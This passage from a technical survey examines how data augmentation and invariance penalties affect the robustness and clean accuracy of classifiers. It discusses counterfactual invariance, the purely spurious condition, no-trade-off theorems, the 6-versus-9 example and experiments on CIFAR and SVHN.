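### Simulated data and rendered images

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated data with five content and five style variables. They measured the fraction of the variation in each group that another model could predict from the learned representation. When the variables were independent, that fraction was 1.00 for content and 0.07 for style. When content influenced style, it was 0.99 for content and 0.80 for style.

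The style score of 0.80 is not necessarily a failure, because any representation that contains the content can predict a style that depends on it. A third setting fits the theory less well. Its variables were correlated only within each group, so content could not predict style, but the style score was still 0.37. The representation must therefore have retained some style information.

Their second test used rendered images of seven kinds of object, such as a teapot, a cow and a dragon. Because they controlled the renderer, they could compare ordinary image alterations with real interventions, in which they changed the position, rotation or colours of the scene and rendered it again.

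| Difference between the copies | Object class | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Re-rendering with new colours | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Re-rendering with new positions | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Re-rendering with new rotations | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The scores measure how well a simple model could predict each factor from the representation. With re-rendering, the representation always kept the class. With small crops alone, the class score fell to 0.14, chance level for seven classes, even though both copies show an object of the same class. Two crops of one image share a background colour, and matching that colour is an easy way to pair them. The theorem rules out this shortcut because a representation that also kept the class would have higher entropy, but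 the theorem covers only an exact minimum with unlimited data. Adding colour distortion to the crops removed the shortcut.

So altering an image can imitate an intervention on one factor and still produce a very different representation. Cropping discarded position, as it should have, but when used alone it also lost the class.

### Counterfactual invariance and causal direction

With labels, the network no longer has to keep all the content, only what helps to predict the answer. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the goal for a nuisance factor $Z$. Let $X(z)$ be the input that would have occurred had $Z$ been $z$ and all else equal. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if

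$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad\text{for all } z,z'.$$

For example, a model that predicts whether shoppers will find a review helpful should perhaps not change its answer when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!".

Ordinary data contain only one version of each input, so nobody can check this equation directly. Veitch and colleagues instead work out what it implies for data that include $Z$. The implication depends on whether the label causes the input or the reverse.

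In the collection where most giraffes but few dogs stand on grassland, the label causes the image. A perfect classifier that ignores the background labels 90% of the grassland pictures and 10% of the others "giraffe". Its predictions are therefore correlated with the background, but among giraffes alone they are the same on any background. The prediction should be independent of the nuisance $Z$, here the background, given the label, $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$, because requiring unconditional independence would rule out the perfect classifier.

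When the label is whether shoppers found a review helpful, the text causes the label, because shoppers vote after reading. Suppose clear reviews get more helpful votes, book reviews are more cheerful and also get more helpful votes than other reviews, and clarity is unrelated to cheerfulness. A predictor based on clarity is then independent of cheerfulness overall, $f(X)\perp Z$. But among reviews that shoppers found helpful, an unclear one is more likely to be cheerful, because it probably got its votes for being about a book. Requiring independence given the label would therefore be a mistake.

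If the nuisance and the label are associated because of how the data were selected, the condition given the label can apply in this direction too. In the fairness literature, where $Z$ might be sex or race, the condition without the label is called demographic parity, and the condition given the label is called equalised odds.

Each condition is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance under its own causal structure. Suppose that, among animals of the same class, moving every animal onto grass changed ten predictions from giraffe to dog and ten others from dog to giraffe. The distribution of predictions would stay the same even though twenty predictions had changed.

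Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, with a penalty for each condition. In one test, they added a meaningless suffix to the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews, and the suffix was correlated with the review score. With the penalty that matched the causal direction, switching the suffix changed 1.4% of predicted labels. With the mismatched penalty, it changed 2.8% at best, and strong versions of that penalty also reduced accuracy. In another test, the model predicted a product's category, and the mismatched penalty made it more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was without a penalty.

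They also prove a guarantee for new domains where the causal relationships and the frequency of each label stay the same but the non-causal association between label and nuisance changes. If the label causes the input, the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor in the new domain. If the input causes the label, the guarantee needs further conditions. In their experiment on helpful reviews, the unpenalised model did worse than chance once the association had reversed strongly enough. Models with the matching penalty did better, though they were somewhat less accurate on the original distribution.

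### The purely spurious condition

Pairs of copies make it possible to enforce counterfactual invariance directly. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, ask when this requires a penalty and when plain augmentation is enough. In their terms, an alteration $t$ preserves the label if it changes only the nuisance, so that $t(X(z))=X(z')$ for some $z'$. Brightening a photograph of a retina satisfies this condition, but adding broken blood vessels doesn't.

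They write $X_Z^\perp$ for the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect, and call the nuisance purely spurious if

$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^\perp, Z.$$

The condition means that someone who knows the unaffected part and the nuisance learns nothing more about the label from the rest of the input. It fails if some feature depends on both the label and the nuisance.

The theorem assumes label-preserving alterations that produce every possible version of each input. If the nuisance is purely spurious, plain augmentation gives the best counterfactually invariant predictor. Hard consistency, which forces the representations of all versions to be exactly equal, gives the same predictor even if the nuisance is not purely spurious. Both results hold for either causal direction, so the direction doesn't need to be known.

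For example, suppose half the animals are giraffes and half are dogs, and a network can see only the animal's coat and the weather. Spots are visible on 80% of the giraffes and 20% of the dogs, and sunshine is present for 90% of the giraffes and 10% of the dogs. Without augmentation, the best estimate of the probability that a spotted animal is a giraffe is 0.97 in sunshine and 0.31 under cloud.

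If every scene is rendered in both kinds of weather, sunshine no longer helps predict the animal, so plain augmentation gives 0.8 in both. Hard consistency also gives 0.8. The two methods agree because the weather is purely spurious.

If the sun casts shadows that are long for giraffes and short for dogs, the shadow depends on both the animal and the weather, so the condition fails.

| Spotted animal | No augmentation | Plain augmentation | Hard consistency |
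|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine, long shadow | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sunshine, short shadow | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cloud | 0.31 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Under cloud, a spotted giraffe and a spotted dog look the same to the network, so they get the same prediction. Hard consistency forces the prediction for each sunny picture to match the one for its cloudy copy, so the network can't use the shadow. Across both kinds of weather, the network's accuracy is 80% and its mean loss is 0.500, compared with 90% and 0.250 for plain augmentation.

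Only hard consistency achieves counterfactual invariance here, but the network with plain augmentation is more useful because it is just as accurate under cloud and more accurate in sunshine. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case loss across domains, because it excludes features that depend on both factors even when they help in every domain. If the association is purely spurious and every value of the nuisance occurs with more than one label, the best invariant predictor is also the one with the lowest worst-case loss.

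The example doesn't quite fit the theorem. Wang and Veitch define an alteration as a function of the image, and no function of the cloudy image could add the right shadow, because the image doesn't show how tall the animal is. Producing both versions requires a renderer or a second photograph.

The condition also fails for the digits 6 and 9, which Simard and colleagues warned about. Turning the paper upside down does not change which digit the writer meant, so a half-turn preserves the label in the causal sense. But the orientation of the shape depends on both the digit and the turn. If a 6 has the same shape as an upside-down 9, a network that is invariant to half-turns cannot tell 6s from 9s.

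Wang and Veitch call ideal augmentation the gold standard for learning invariant representations, but they give three reasons why augmentation falls short of this ideal in practice. An alteration may change the correct label, as when changing a bird's colour changes its species. Hand-made alterations also rarely cover every version of an input. Finally, a network can memorise the alterations it trained on and still fail on new ones.

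### Factors that depend on both label and domain

Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, argue that features like the shadow create a trade-off between invariance and predictive power. Their simulation has a label $Y$, a domain $D$ and three factors,

$$G_1 = Y+N_1,\qquad G_2 = 2Y+2D+N_2,\qquad G_3 = D+N_3,$$

where $Y$ and $D$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and the noise is standard normal. They penalised differences in the distribution of the representation between mixtures of domains. With their heaviest penalty, a classifier could no longer tell the domains apart, but accuracy on the label was only 54.2%.

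Chevalley and colleagues attribute this to a strong correlation between $Y$ and $D$, but the two are independent in their equations. The equations also allow much better invariant predictors. $G_1$ alone, which does not depend on the domain, gives 69% accuracy. The domain also cancels out of $G_2-2G_3$, and combining that difference with $G_1$ raises accuracy to 75%. A linear rule that uses all three factors without having to be invariant reaches about 81%. Invariance should therefore lower accuracy by only around 6 percentage points in this simulation. The rest of the loss must come from the training, perhaps because such a heavy penalty pushed the representation towards a constant.

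### Choosing alterations that act like interventions

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, by Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, gives a condition that an alteration must meet. Let $h_d$ be the features caused by the domain and $h_y$ those caused by the label, with $x=f(h_d,h_y)$. The condition is

$$\mathrm{aug}(f(h_d,h_y)) = f(do(h_d),h_y),$$

so altering the finished image must give the same result as intervening on the domain features before the image exists. For example, rotating a scanned digit has the same effect as rotating the paper before scanning it.

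Since nobody observes $h_d$, Ilse and colleagues select alterations indirectly. They train a separate domain classifier with each candidate alteration and keep the alterations that give the lowest accuracy. They then use plain augmentation with no invariance penalty. The table gives their average accuracy on held-out domains, except for Colored MNIST, which has a single test domain.

| Dataset | No augmentation | Selected alterations | All candidates |
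|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST (digits at four angles) | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST (digits with misleading colours) | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

On Rotated MNIST and PACS, using every candidate augmentation was worse than using none. Random rotation was especially harmful on PACS, where animals and people usually appear upright. An augmentation can remove useful evidence even when it leaves the correct label unchanged. Rotating a picture of a horse, for example, does not change its label, but it removes an orientation cue that helps the network recognise the horse.

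The selection method can't detect that problem by itself. If label and domain are correlated, an alteration that destroys the label's features also makes the domain harder to recognise, so it may score well. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that an alteration may affect features caused by the label, but argue that it can still help if it removes more misleading information than useful information. In a simulation with five domain features and five label features, adding noise to at least three of the domain features gave a lower error than ordinary training, even when some of the label features also received noise.

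*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) uses alterations for a different purpose, to estimate the effect of $X$ on $Y$ when a hidden factor influences both. If the true effect $f$ satisfies $f(gx)=f(x)$ for an alteration $g$, training on altered inputs is equivalent to a soft intervention on the process that produces $X$.

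Suppose $Y=X_1+C$ and $X_2=C+N$, where $C$ is hidden and $X_1$, $C$ and $N$ are independent with variance 1. $X_2$ has no effect on $Y$, but a regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ and $X_2$ gives it a coefficient of 1/2 because it carries information about $C$. Adding random noise to $X_2$ leaves the true effect unchanged and reduces the bias without removing it. Noise with variance 2 lowers the coefficient to 1/4, and noise with variance 8 lowers it to 1/10. If $C$ also influenced $X_1$, the coefficient of $X_1$ would be biased too, and noise on $X_2$ could not correct it.

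Akbar and colleagues go further and treat the random setting of the alteration somewhat like an instrumental variable, which is a source of variation in $X$ that affects $Y$ only through $X$. Unlike a true instrument, the setting generally can't identify the effect of $X$ on $Y$. But in their linear analysis, combining this approach with the ordinary loss works like training on the worst available alteration, and it reduces the bias more than random alterations do.

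### Few and noisy pairs

The theorems on augmentation assume exact copies that cover every version of the nuisance. In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues study what happens with a limited number of imperfect "invariant pairs", such as photographs of one bird against different backgrounds. The two members of a pair should have the same content, but they also differ in small, unintended ways.

They work with features $z$ from a fixed, pretrained network and a classifier with score $w^\top z$. Let $\delta_j$ be the difference between the features of pair $j$. With $k$ pairs, the squared invariance penalty is

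$$\lambda\, w^\top \Sigma\, w, \qquad \Sigma=\frac1k\sum_j \delta_j\delta_j^\top.$$

It penalises every direction in which the pairs vary, including those that vary only through noise, in proportion to the variation. GRIT instead finds the few directions with the most variation, removes them from the features completely, and trains the classifier on what remains.

A collection of pairs then needs two properties, which Bai and colleagues call coverage and precision. Coverage means that the pairs vary in every way the classifier should ignore. Precision means that they don't lead the method to discard useful features.

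In the UrbanCars dataset, both the background and a second object are misleading clues to the type of car, so pairs that vary only one of them give poor coverage. GRIT's accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was 56.7% with 256 pairs that varied only the background, 43.8% with 256 that varied only the object, and 71.9% with 128 of each. The invariance penalty followed the same pattern, at 52.9%, 42.6% and 68.3%. Training with the background pairs also made the classifier more vulnerable to the second object, possibly because a classifier that loses one misleading clue relies more on another. When the second object became misleading, accuracy was 65.1% with the penalty and 68.4% with GRIT, compared with 76.0% for ordinary training.

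Poor precision affects the penalty more than it affects GRIT. Part of the bound that Bai and colleagues prove for the penalty's loss in a new domain is

$$\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}\|w^*\|^2+\frac{\rho^2}{8\lambda(g+\sigma^2)}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance in each direction, $w^*$ is the best classifier that uses only stable features, $\rho$ limits the size of the shift, and $g$ measures how well the pairs cover the nuisance direction they cover least. A heavier penalty lowers the second term but raises the first, because the noise makes the penalty suppress stable features too. At the best $\lambda$, the sum is $\rho\sigma\|w^*\|/(2\sqrt{g+\sigma^2})$, which does not fall as the number of pairs grows. The corresponding term for GRIT shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$, provided GRIT removes the right number of directions.

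These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the penalty must do worse, but with many pairs it did do worse than GRIT in an experiment on digits with two misleading colour cues. The penalty was competitive when there were few pairs, but with 4,096 pairs its accuracy was 71.4% and GRIT's was 80.0%. On another coloured-digit dataset with 256 pairs, ordinary training reached 17.0%, the penalty 57.2% and GRIT 67.9%.

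If GRIT removes too few directions, a large enough shift along one that remains can ruin a classifier that uses it, and if it removes too many, it may lose stable features. It also assumes that the stable features form a linear subspace. This assumption fails if, for example, the background changes how the pretrained network represents the bird itself.

### Spurious features that no copy changes

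The penalty does not discourage a model from relying on a misleading feature that stays the same across copies of an image, such as a watermark on every giraffe photograph. *Invariant Representation Learning via Decoupling Style and Spurious Features* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats style and spurious features as separate problems.

Removing the second kind requires another assumption. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) considers spurious features that are stable in every training domain but change in a new one. It assumes that truly invariant features vary less within each class than these spurious ones. The watermark violates that assumption because it is identical in every picture, while the giraffes vary.

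*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) uses the task as the extra source of information when training systems to act from images. A consistency loss first pushes style out of the content features. The system then reconstructs the original image's representation from the altered copy's content and the original's style. Any of the copy's style left in the content features conflicts with the original's style and makes the reconstruction worse. A further step separates the remaining features by whether they matter for the task, and only those that do guide the system's actions.

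## What proofs say about the cost in clean accuracy

Requiring invariance rules out some classifiers, so with unlimited data and perfect training, the best invariant classifier can match the best unrestricted one on clean images but not beat it. With limited data, the invariant classifier can be more accurate, because choosing from fewer classifiers reduces overfitting to noise. Some proofs address when invariance does not reduce clean accuracy given unlimited data, and others address how much data it saves when data is limited.

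### The no-trade-off theorems

The main results on the first question come from Yang and colleagues, who sort all images into transformation sets. A set might hold every version of one giraffe photograph tilted by up to 15° either way. Each image belongs to exactly one set, written $G^x$ for the image $x$, so the sets never overlap. A classifier is invariant if its output is constant on every set. The robust loss charges it for the worst member of the set:

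$$L_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{x'\in G^X}\ell(f(x'),Y)\Big].$$

Their first theorem assumes that the model can represent every invariant function. Under this assumption, every minimiser of the robust loss is invariant, and minimising the *ordinary* loss with the invariance penalty held at zero also minimises the robust loss.

Suppose a set contains two equally common photographs of the same blurred animal, one upright and one tilted. In such pictures the animal is a giraffe 80% of the time and a dog otherwise, and the tilt gives no clue as to which. A classifier gives a giraffe a probability of 0.9 for the upright picture and 0.7 for the tilted one. An adversary who knows the label shows it the tilted picture when the animal is a giraffe and the upright one when it is a dog, so its expected loss is 0.746. A classifier that gives 0.8 for both pictures has an expected loss of 0.500.

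The general proof makes the same replacement. On any set where the outputs differ, the adversary can cause at least as much loss as the worst single output would, so replacing all the outputs with the one that has the lowest expected loss can't increase the robust loss. Yang and colleagues assert that the replacement strictly decreases the robust loss, which requires the best output to be unique. It is unique for predicted probabilities under the usual label loss, but not for logits, because adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The theorem is therefore best read as a statement about probabilities.

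The second theorem is the one about clean accuracy. It adds the condition

$$Y\perp X\mid G^X,$$

which means that once the set is known, the particular member carries no further information about the label. The minimiser of the robust loss then also minimises the ordinary loss. In the blurred example, the classifier with 0.9 and 0.7 has an ordinary loss of 0.535, and the constant 0.8 wins here too, with 0.500, because 0.8 is the correct probability for both pictures.

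If the tilt is informative, so that 90% of the upright pictures and 70% of the tilted ones show giraffes, the best unrestricted classifier outputs those probabilities and has a loss of 0.468. The best invariant classifier still outputs 0.8 for both pictures and has a loss of 0.500. For the label loss, exact invariance always raises the lowest achievable loss by the conditional mutual information $I(Y;X\mid G^X)$, the average amount of information about the label that the member adds to the set. Here it is 0.032. Accuracy doesn't change, since "giraffe" remains the best answer for both pictures.

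The second half of the theorem is the converse, that every minimiser of the ordinary loss is invariant. This requires a loss with a single best output and data that already cover each transformation set. If the collection contains tilted giraffes, a classifier that handles them inconsistently has a higher ordinary loss, so ordinary training on unlimited data would learn the invariance without the penalty. Yang and colleagues connect this with their results on photographs of house numbers, where orientation varies naturally and invariance training raised clean accuracy.

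If every photograph in the data is upright, the ordinary loss does not constrain a model's predictions on tilted images. The model can then be invariant to tilt without losing clean accuracy, but ordinary training does not encourage it. Yang and colleagues exclude this case by definition, since their transformation sets contain only images that the data distribution can produce.

### Sixes, nines and sunshine

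The digits 6 and 9 violate the independence condition as badly as possible in a task that has ten digits, each making up 10% of the data, and requires invariance to half-turns. If a half-turned 6 looks exactly like some real 9, the two share a transformation set, and within that set the orientation completely determines the label.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, give a lower bound on error that applies to style-invariant classifiers. Such a classifier must give the same label to all the images that style changes turn into one another. It does best by choosing the most common label in each such group, and it gets the other images wrong. Its error is therefore at least the total share of images with a minority label in their group. A sufficiently flexible model can reach this bound.

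In the digit example, the classifier misclassifies either the 6s or the 9s, so the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. If half of the 9s had straight tails, which no rotated 6 has, the classifier would misclassify only the 9s with curved tails, and the best possible accuracy would be 95%.

The first theorem still holds here. A perfect ordinary classifier misreads both digits when an adversary rotates them, so its worst-case accuracy is at most 80%. The invariant classifier has 90% clean accuracy and 90% worst-case accuracy, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by 10 percentage points. Limiting the rotations to small angles avoids the conflict, which is one reason Yang and colleagues use subsets of rotations instead of the full circle.

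Unlike exact invariance, a finite penalty can preserve clean accuracy. Suppose a classifier of 6s and 9s is trained with the task loss on the original digits only, plus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between its predictions for each digit and for the same digit rotated by a half-turn. With $\lambda=1$, the best classifier gives the correct digit a probability of about 0.60 and the other about 0.40. With $\lambda=10$, it gives the correct digit about 0.51. In this idealised case, the best classifier labels every original digit correctly for any finite $\lambda$. Plain augmentation does worse because it trains on turned 6s labelled "6" alongside identical real 9s labelled "9", so the best classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5.

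The condition can also fail for an invariance that the designer wants. In the earlier example, the network sees only an animal's coat and the weather, and most giraffes appear in sunshine and most dogs under cloud. The classifier with the highest clean accuracy uses the weather and is right 90% of the time, while one that ignores the weather uses the coat and is right 80% of the time. If the association between animal and weather reverses in a new dataset, the weather classifier's accuracy drops to 10% and the coat classifier's stays at 80%.

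*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes this as a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Using every predictive correlation improves accuracy on a fixed distribution, but robustness requires using only the stable ones. The paper proposes to resolve the conflict by judging models on their accuracy under interventions. That changes which accuracy is measured but does not recover the 10 points lost on the original distribution. Those points are lost only because the coat leaves some doubt about which animal it is. If the picture showed the whole animal clearly, the weather would add no information and ignoring it would not lower accuracy.

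### Why small pixel changes are different

Two well-known constructions prove that robustness to small changes in every input value can require lower clean accuracy, even with unlimited data. In one of them, from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95. Each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is tiny.

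With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all of them gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta=0.06$ moves that average to the mean of the opposite class, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Nothing can combine the two advantages. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has accuracy under this attack of at most

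$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$ this bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature indicates $+1$ and whose weak features indicate $-1$. These make up 5% of clean inputs of class $-1$ and 95% of attacked inputs of class $+1$. A classifier that answers $-1$ on them to protect its clean accuracy gets all of those attacked inputs wrong.

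*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler example. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels, and lets the attacker move a point by up to $\varepsilon$. The classifier that labels every piece correctly has no clean error, but the attacker can always reach a neighbouring piece, so the classifier's error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without an attack, which is the best possible under attack.

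Yang and colleagues point out that in such constructions an input belongs to more than one perturbation set. Every point has its own neighbourhood, and the neighbourhoods overlap. A classifier that is constant on each neighbourhood must therefore be constant along any chain of overlapping neighbourhoods. In Zhang and colleagues' example the chain runs from 0 to 1, so only a constant classifier meets the requirement.

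In the example with weak features, such chains connect all inputs that have the same $x_1$. This gives two separate sets, one for each value of $x_1$, but the weak features still predict the label within each set. So the independence condition fails, as it does for 6 and 9, and exact invariance lowers clean accuracy by nearly 5 points.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and these constructions to the group structure of rotations and shifts. That structure supplies the separate sets, but half-turns also form a group and still lower clean accuracy on the digits by 10 points. Avoiding a loss of clean accuracy depends on the label condition. Conversely, if every two inputs from different classes were more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, their neighbourhoods could not meet, and a classifier that was both perfectly accurate and robust to pixel changes would exist. Tsipras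 and colleagues acknowledge that their distribution implicitly rules out such a classifier. Their theorem proves that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but does not establish whether it is unavoidable for photographs.

### What invariance saves when data are limited

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, assume exact invariance in distribution, meaning that altering every image would leave the joint distribution of images and labels unchanged. For any function $f$, let $\bar f(x)$ be its average over all altered versions of $x$. Then $\bar f$ has the same mean as $f$, and

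$$\mathrm{Cov}\,f(X)=\mathrm{Cov}\,\bar f(X)+\mathbb E_X\,\mathrm{Cov}_g f(gX),$$

where $g$ is a random alteration. Averaging removes the second term.

Suppose a network's loss is 1 on a photograph and 3 on its mirror image, and 5 and 7 on another pair, with all four images equally likely. The mean loss is 4 and the variance is 5. Averaging the loss within each pair gives 2 and 6, which still have a mean of 4 but a variance of only 4. For a training set of a given size, this averaging therefore gives a more precise estimate of the loss, and the same reasoning applies to the gradients used in training. Chen and colleagues show that in large samples the fitted parameters never have a larger variance with augmentation than without it.

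The assumption is stronger than the independence condition in the no-trade-off theorem. If the alterations include half-turns, for example, it requires upside-down giraffes to be as common as upright ones. When the assumption holds only approximately, averaging introduces a bias, and the bound of Chen and colleagues on the excess loss gains a term proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of original and altered images. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The added term doesn't shrink as the training set grows, but the reduction in variance from averaging does, so an imperfect invariance can help when data is limited and hurt when there is more of it. Tsipras and colleagues observed such a pattern when they trained networks on attacked images. This training raised clean accuracy for small training sets, most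 clearly on handwritten digits, but lowered it as the sets grew.

These variance results concern plain augmentation. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compare it directly with the penalty. They study linear regression with $d$ features, $N$ original examples and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The altered copies keep the correct answer and change the inputs in $d_{\text{aug}}$ independent directions. Under an infinitely heavy penalty, the expected excess error is

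$$\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N},$$

and under plain augmentation on the same copies it is

$$\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}}+d')\,\sigma^2}{N},\qquad 0\le d'\le d_{\text{aug}}.$$

The penalty removes the altered directions from the problem, whereas plain augmentation may still fit noise in them. In a simulation with 30 features, 50 examples and $\sigma=1$, altering 25 directions reduces the error with the penalty to 0.1. The formula for plain augmentation allows an error anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6.

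The value of $d'$ depends on how the altered copies change the irrelevant features, as an example with one such feature, $x$, shows. If each copy reverses the sign of $x$, every label appears equally often with $x$ and $-x$, so plain augmentation gives the feature a weight of exactly zero and $d'=0$. If each copy doubles $x$ instead, plain augmentation only shrinks the noisy weight to 60% of its original size, and $d'=0.9$. The penalty sets the weight to zero in both cases, so in this example it has an advantage only when augmentation is incomplete. This is consistent with Wang and Veitch's theorem that complete augmentation needs no penalty when the nuisance is purely spurious.

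For a small neural network with one hidden layer, Yang, Dong and colleagues derive an error bound for the penalty that again depends on $d-d_{\text{aug}}$, and they estimate a larger bound for plain augmentation. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison suggests that the penalty has an advantage but does not prove it. Their result for deep classifiers uses unlabelled images to enforce the penalty. The number of labelled images needed then grows roughly as $K\log K$ for $K$ classes, regardless of network size, provided the alterations link enough images within each class. The number of unlabelled images needed does depend on network size.

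They also tested two of these predictions with 10,000 labelled images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. With one altered copy per image, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 67.9% to 70.1%. With fifteen copies the gain was only 1.0 point, as expected if the penalty mainly compensates for missing copies.

### From ideal minimisers to trained networks

The no-trade-off theorems apply to exact minimisers, but training a neural network may end far from one. If training did reach one, the first theorem would make the penalty redundant, because minimising the robust loss already gives an invariant classifier. Yang and colleagues add a penalty because that minimum is hard to find, so the case for combining the penalty with the robust loss rests on experiments.

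Requiring invariance can lower clean accuracy when the model's capacity is limited, even if no labels conflict. Suppose a feature equals 1 for dogs and 3 for giraffes, and the alteration reverses its sign. Negative values never occur in the data, so no labels conflict, and a classifier based on $x^2$ is both invariant and perfectly accurate. But if the model can only compute a score $wx+b$, invariance forces $w=0$ and accuracy falls to 50%. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the model can represent every invariant function. Wang and colleagues call alterations that lead outside the data distribution extrinsic, and also show that these can help or harm.

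The linear bound also assumes that the data determine a unique solution, which requires at least as many examples as features, counting altered copies. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) studies the case where many weight vectors fit the data perfectly and training picks the smallest. Adding an altered copy with the correct answer can then raise the clean error. Suppose the true weights are $(1,1,0)$ and the features are independent with mean zero and variances 1, 1 and 9. Training on the single example $(1,0,0)$, whose answer is 1, gives the weights $(1,0,0)$ and an expected squared error of 1. The altered copy $(2,-1,1)$ also has the answer 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are $(1,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, which raise the error to 2.5. An exact invariance penalty gives the same weights because it imposes the same equations.

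Real alterations also don't match transformation sets exactly. An image's position in the set is unknown during training, so covering a set that spans 15° either way requires searching 30° either way, which sometimes turns an already tilted picture to 45°. The search ranges of different images then overlap, and exact invariance on all of them would extend step by step to the full circle, so a 6 and a 9 would have to produce the same output. Rotating a grid of pixels also blurs the image slightly and leaves empty corners, which the original photographs don't have.

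Some alterations change the correct answer. Yang, Dong and colleagues prove that even then, training with the penalty and the best choice of $\lambda$ has excess error that tends to zero as the data grow, while plain augmentation keeps a permanent bias. Their penalised method applies the task loss only to original examples, and the best $\lambda$ tends to zero as the data grow, so the method turns into ordinary training without augmentation. The result therefore doesn't show that the penalty tolerates wrong invariances.

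With $\lambda$ fixed, enforcing the wrong invariance can lower accuracy. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, each copy of an image went through between one and ten random transformations in a row, with $\lambda$ kept at 10. With one transformation, accuracy was 70.7% with the penalty and 68.6% with plain augmentation. With ten, which distorted many images badly, it was 69.0% with the penalty and 69.7% without. A smaller $\lambda$ might have avoided the loss.

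## Supervised training with and without the penalty

Researchers test the penalty's effect by training pairs of networks, one with the penalty and one without, and keeping everything else as similar as possible.

### Rotations and shifts

Yang and colleagues did this in 2019 with a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They used rotations of up to 30° and small shifts, and measured worst-case accuracy on Engstrom and colleagues' grid of 775 versions of each picture.

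Some networks trained on random alterations. For others, the procedure drew ten random alterations of each picture at every step and kept the one on which the network performed worst ("worst of ten"). The table gives averages over five runs, with KL divergence as the penalty.

| Dataset and copies | Clean, no penalty | Clean, penalty | Worst-case, no penalty | Worst-case, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
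| CIFAR-10, random | 89.93% | 89.47% | 58.29% | 73.22% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.76% | 90.41% | 71.17% | 77.47% |
| SVHN, random | 93.97% | 96.23% | 82.60% | 90.92% |
| SVHN, worst of ten | 96.03% | 96.13% | 90.35% | 92.71% |

The penalty raised worst-case accuracy in every row, and it helped most with random copies. On both datasets, training on random copies with the penalty gave worst-case accuracy at least as high as training on the worst of ten copies without it, and it doesn't require a search for the worst copy. Networks trained without rotations had worst-case accuracies of 9.52% on CIFAR-10 and 18.85% on SVHN.

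Clean accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 and rose on SVHN. Part of the 2.26-point rise on SVHN with random copies made up for accuracy lost to the rotations, since a network trained without rotations reached 95.48% clean accuracy. The 0.10-point rise with the worst of ten is within the noise of five runs, although a squared-distance penalty gave a clearer rise, to 96.53%.

These pairs of runs differ in more than the penalty. With random copies, the penalised network also processes the unaltered picture, while the other network sees only the altered one. When the worst of ten copies is used, the penalised run keeps the copy whose prediction differs most from the original's, while the other run keeps the copy with the highest label loss. Yang and colleagues report another set of runs that avoids both problems. These runs all compute the task loss on both the original and the copy with the highest label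 loss, with or without a penalty on the squared distance between their logits.

| Dataset | Clean, no penalty | Clean, penalty | Worst-case, no penalty | Worst-case, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.44% | 91.13% | 68.14% | 75.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.03% | 68.54% | 35.93% | 49.30% |
| SVHN | 96.56% | 96.41% | 88.83% | 92.17% |

The gain in worst-case accuracy survives this stricter comparison, but the clean cost on CIFAR-10 is larger and the clean gain on SVHN disappears.

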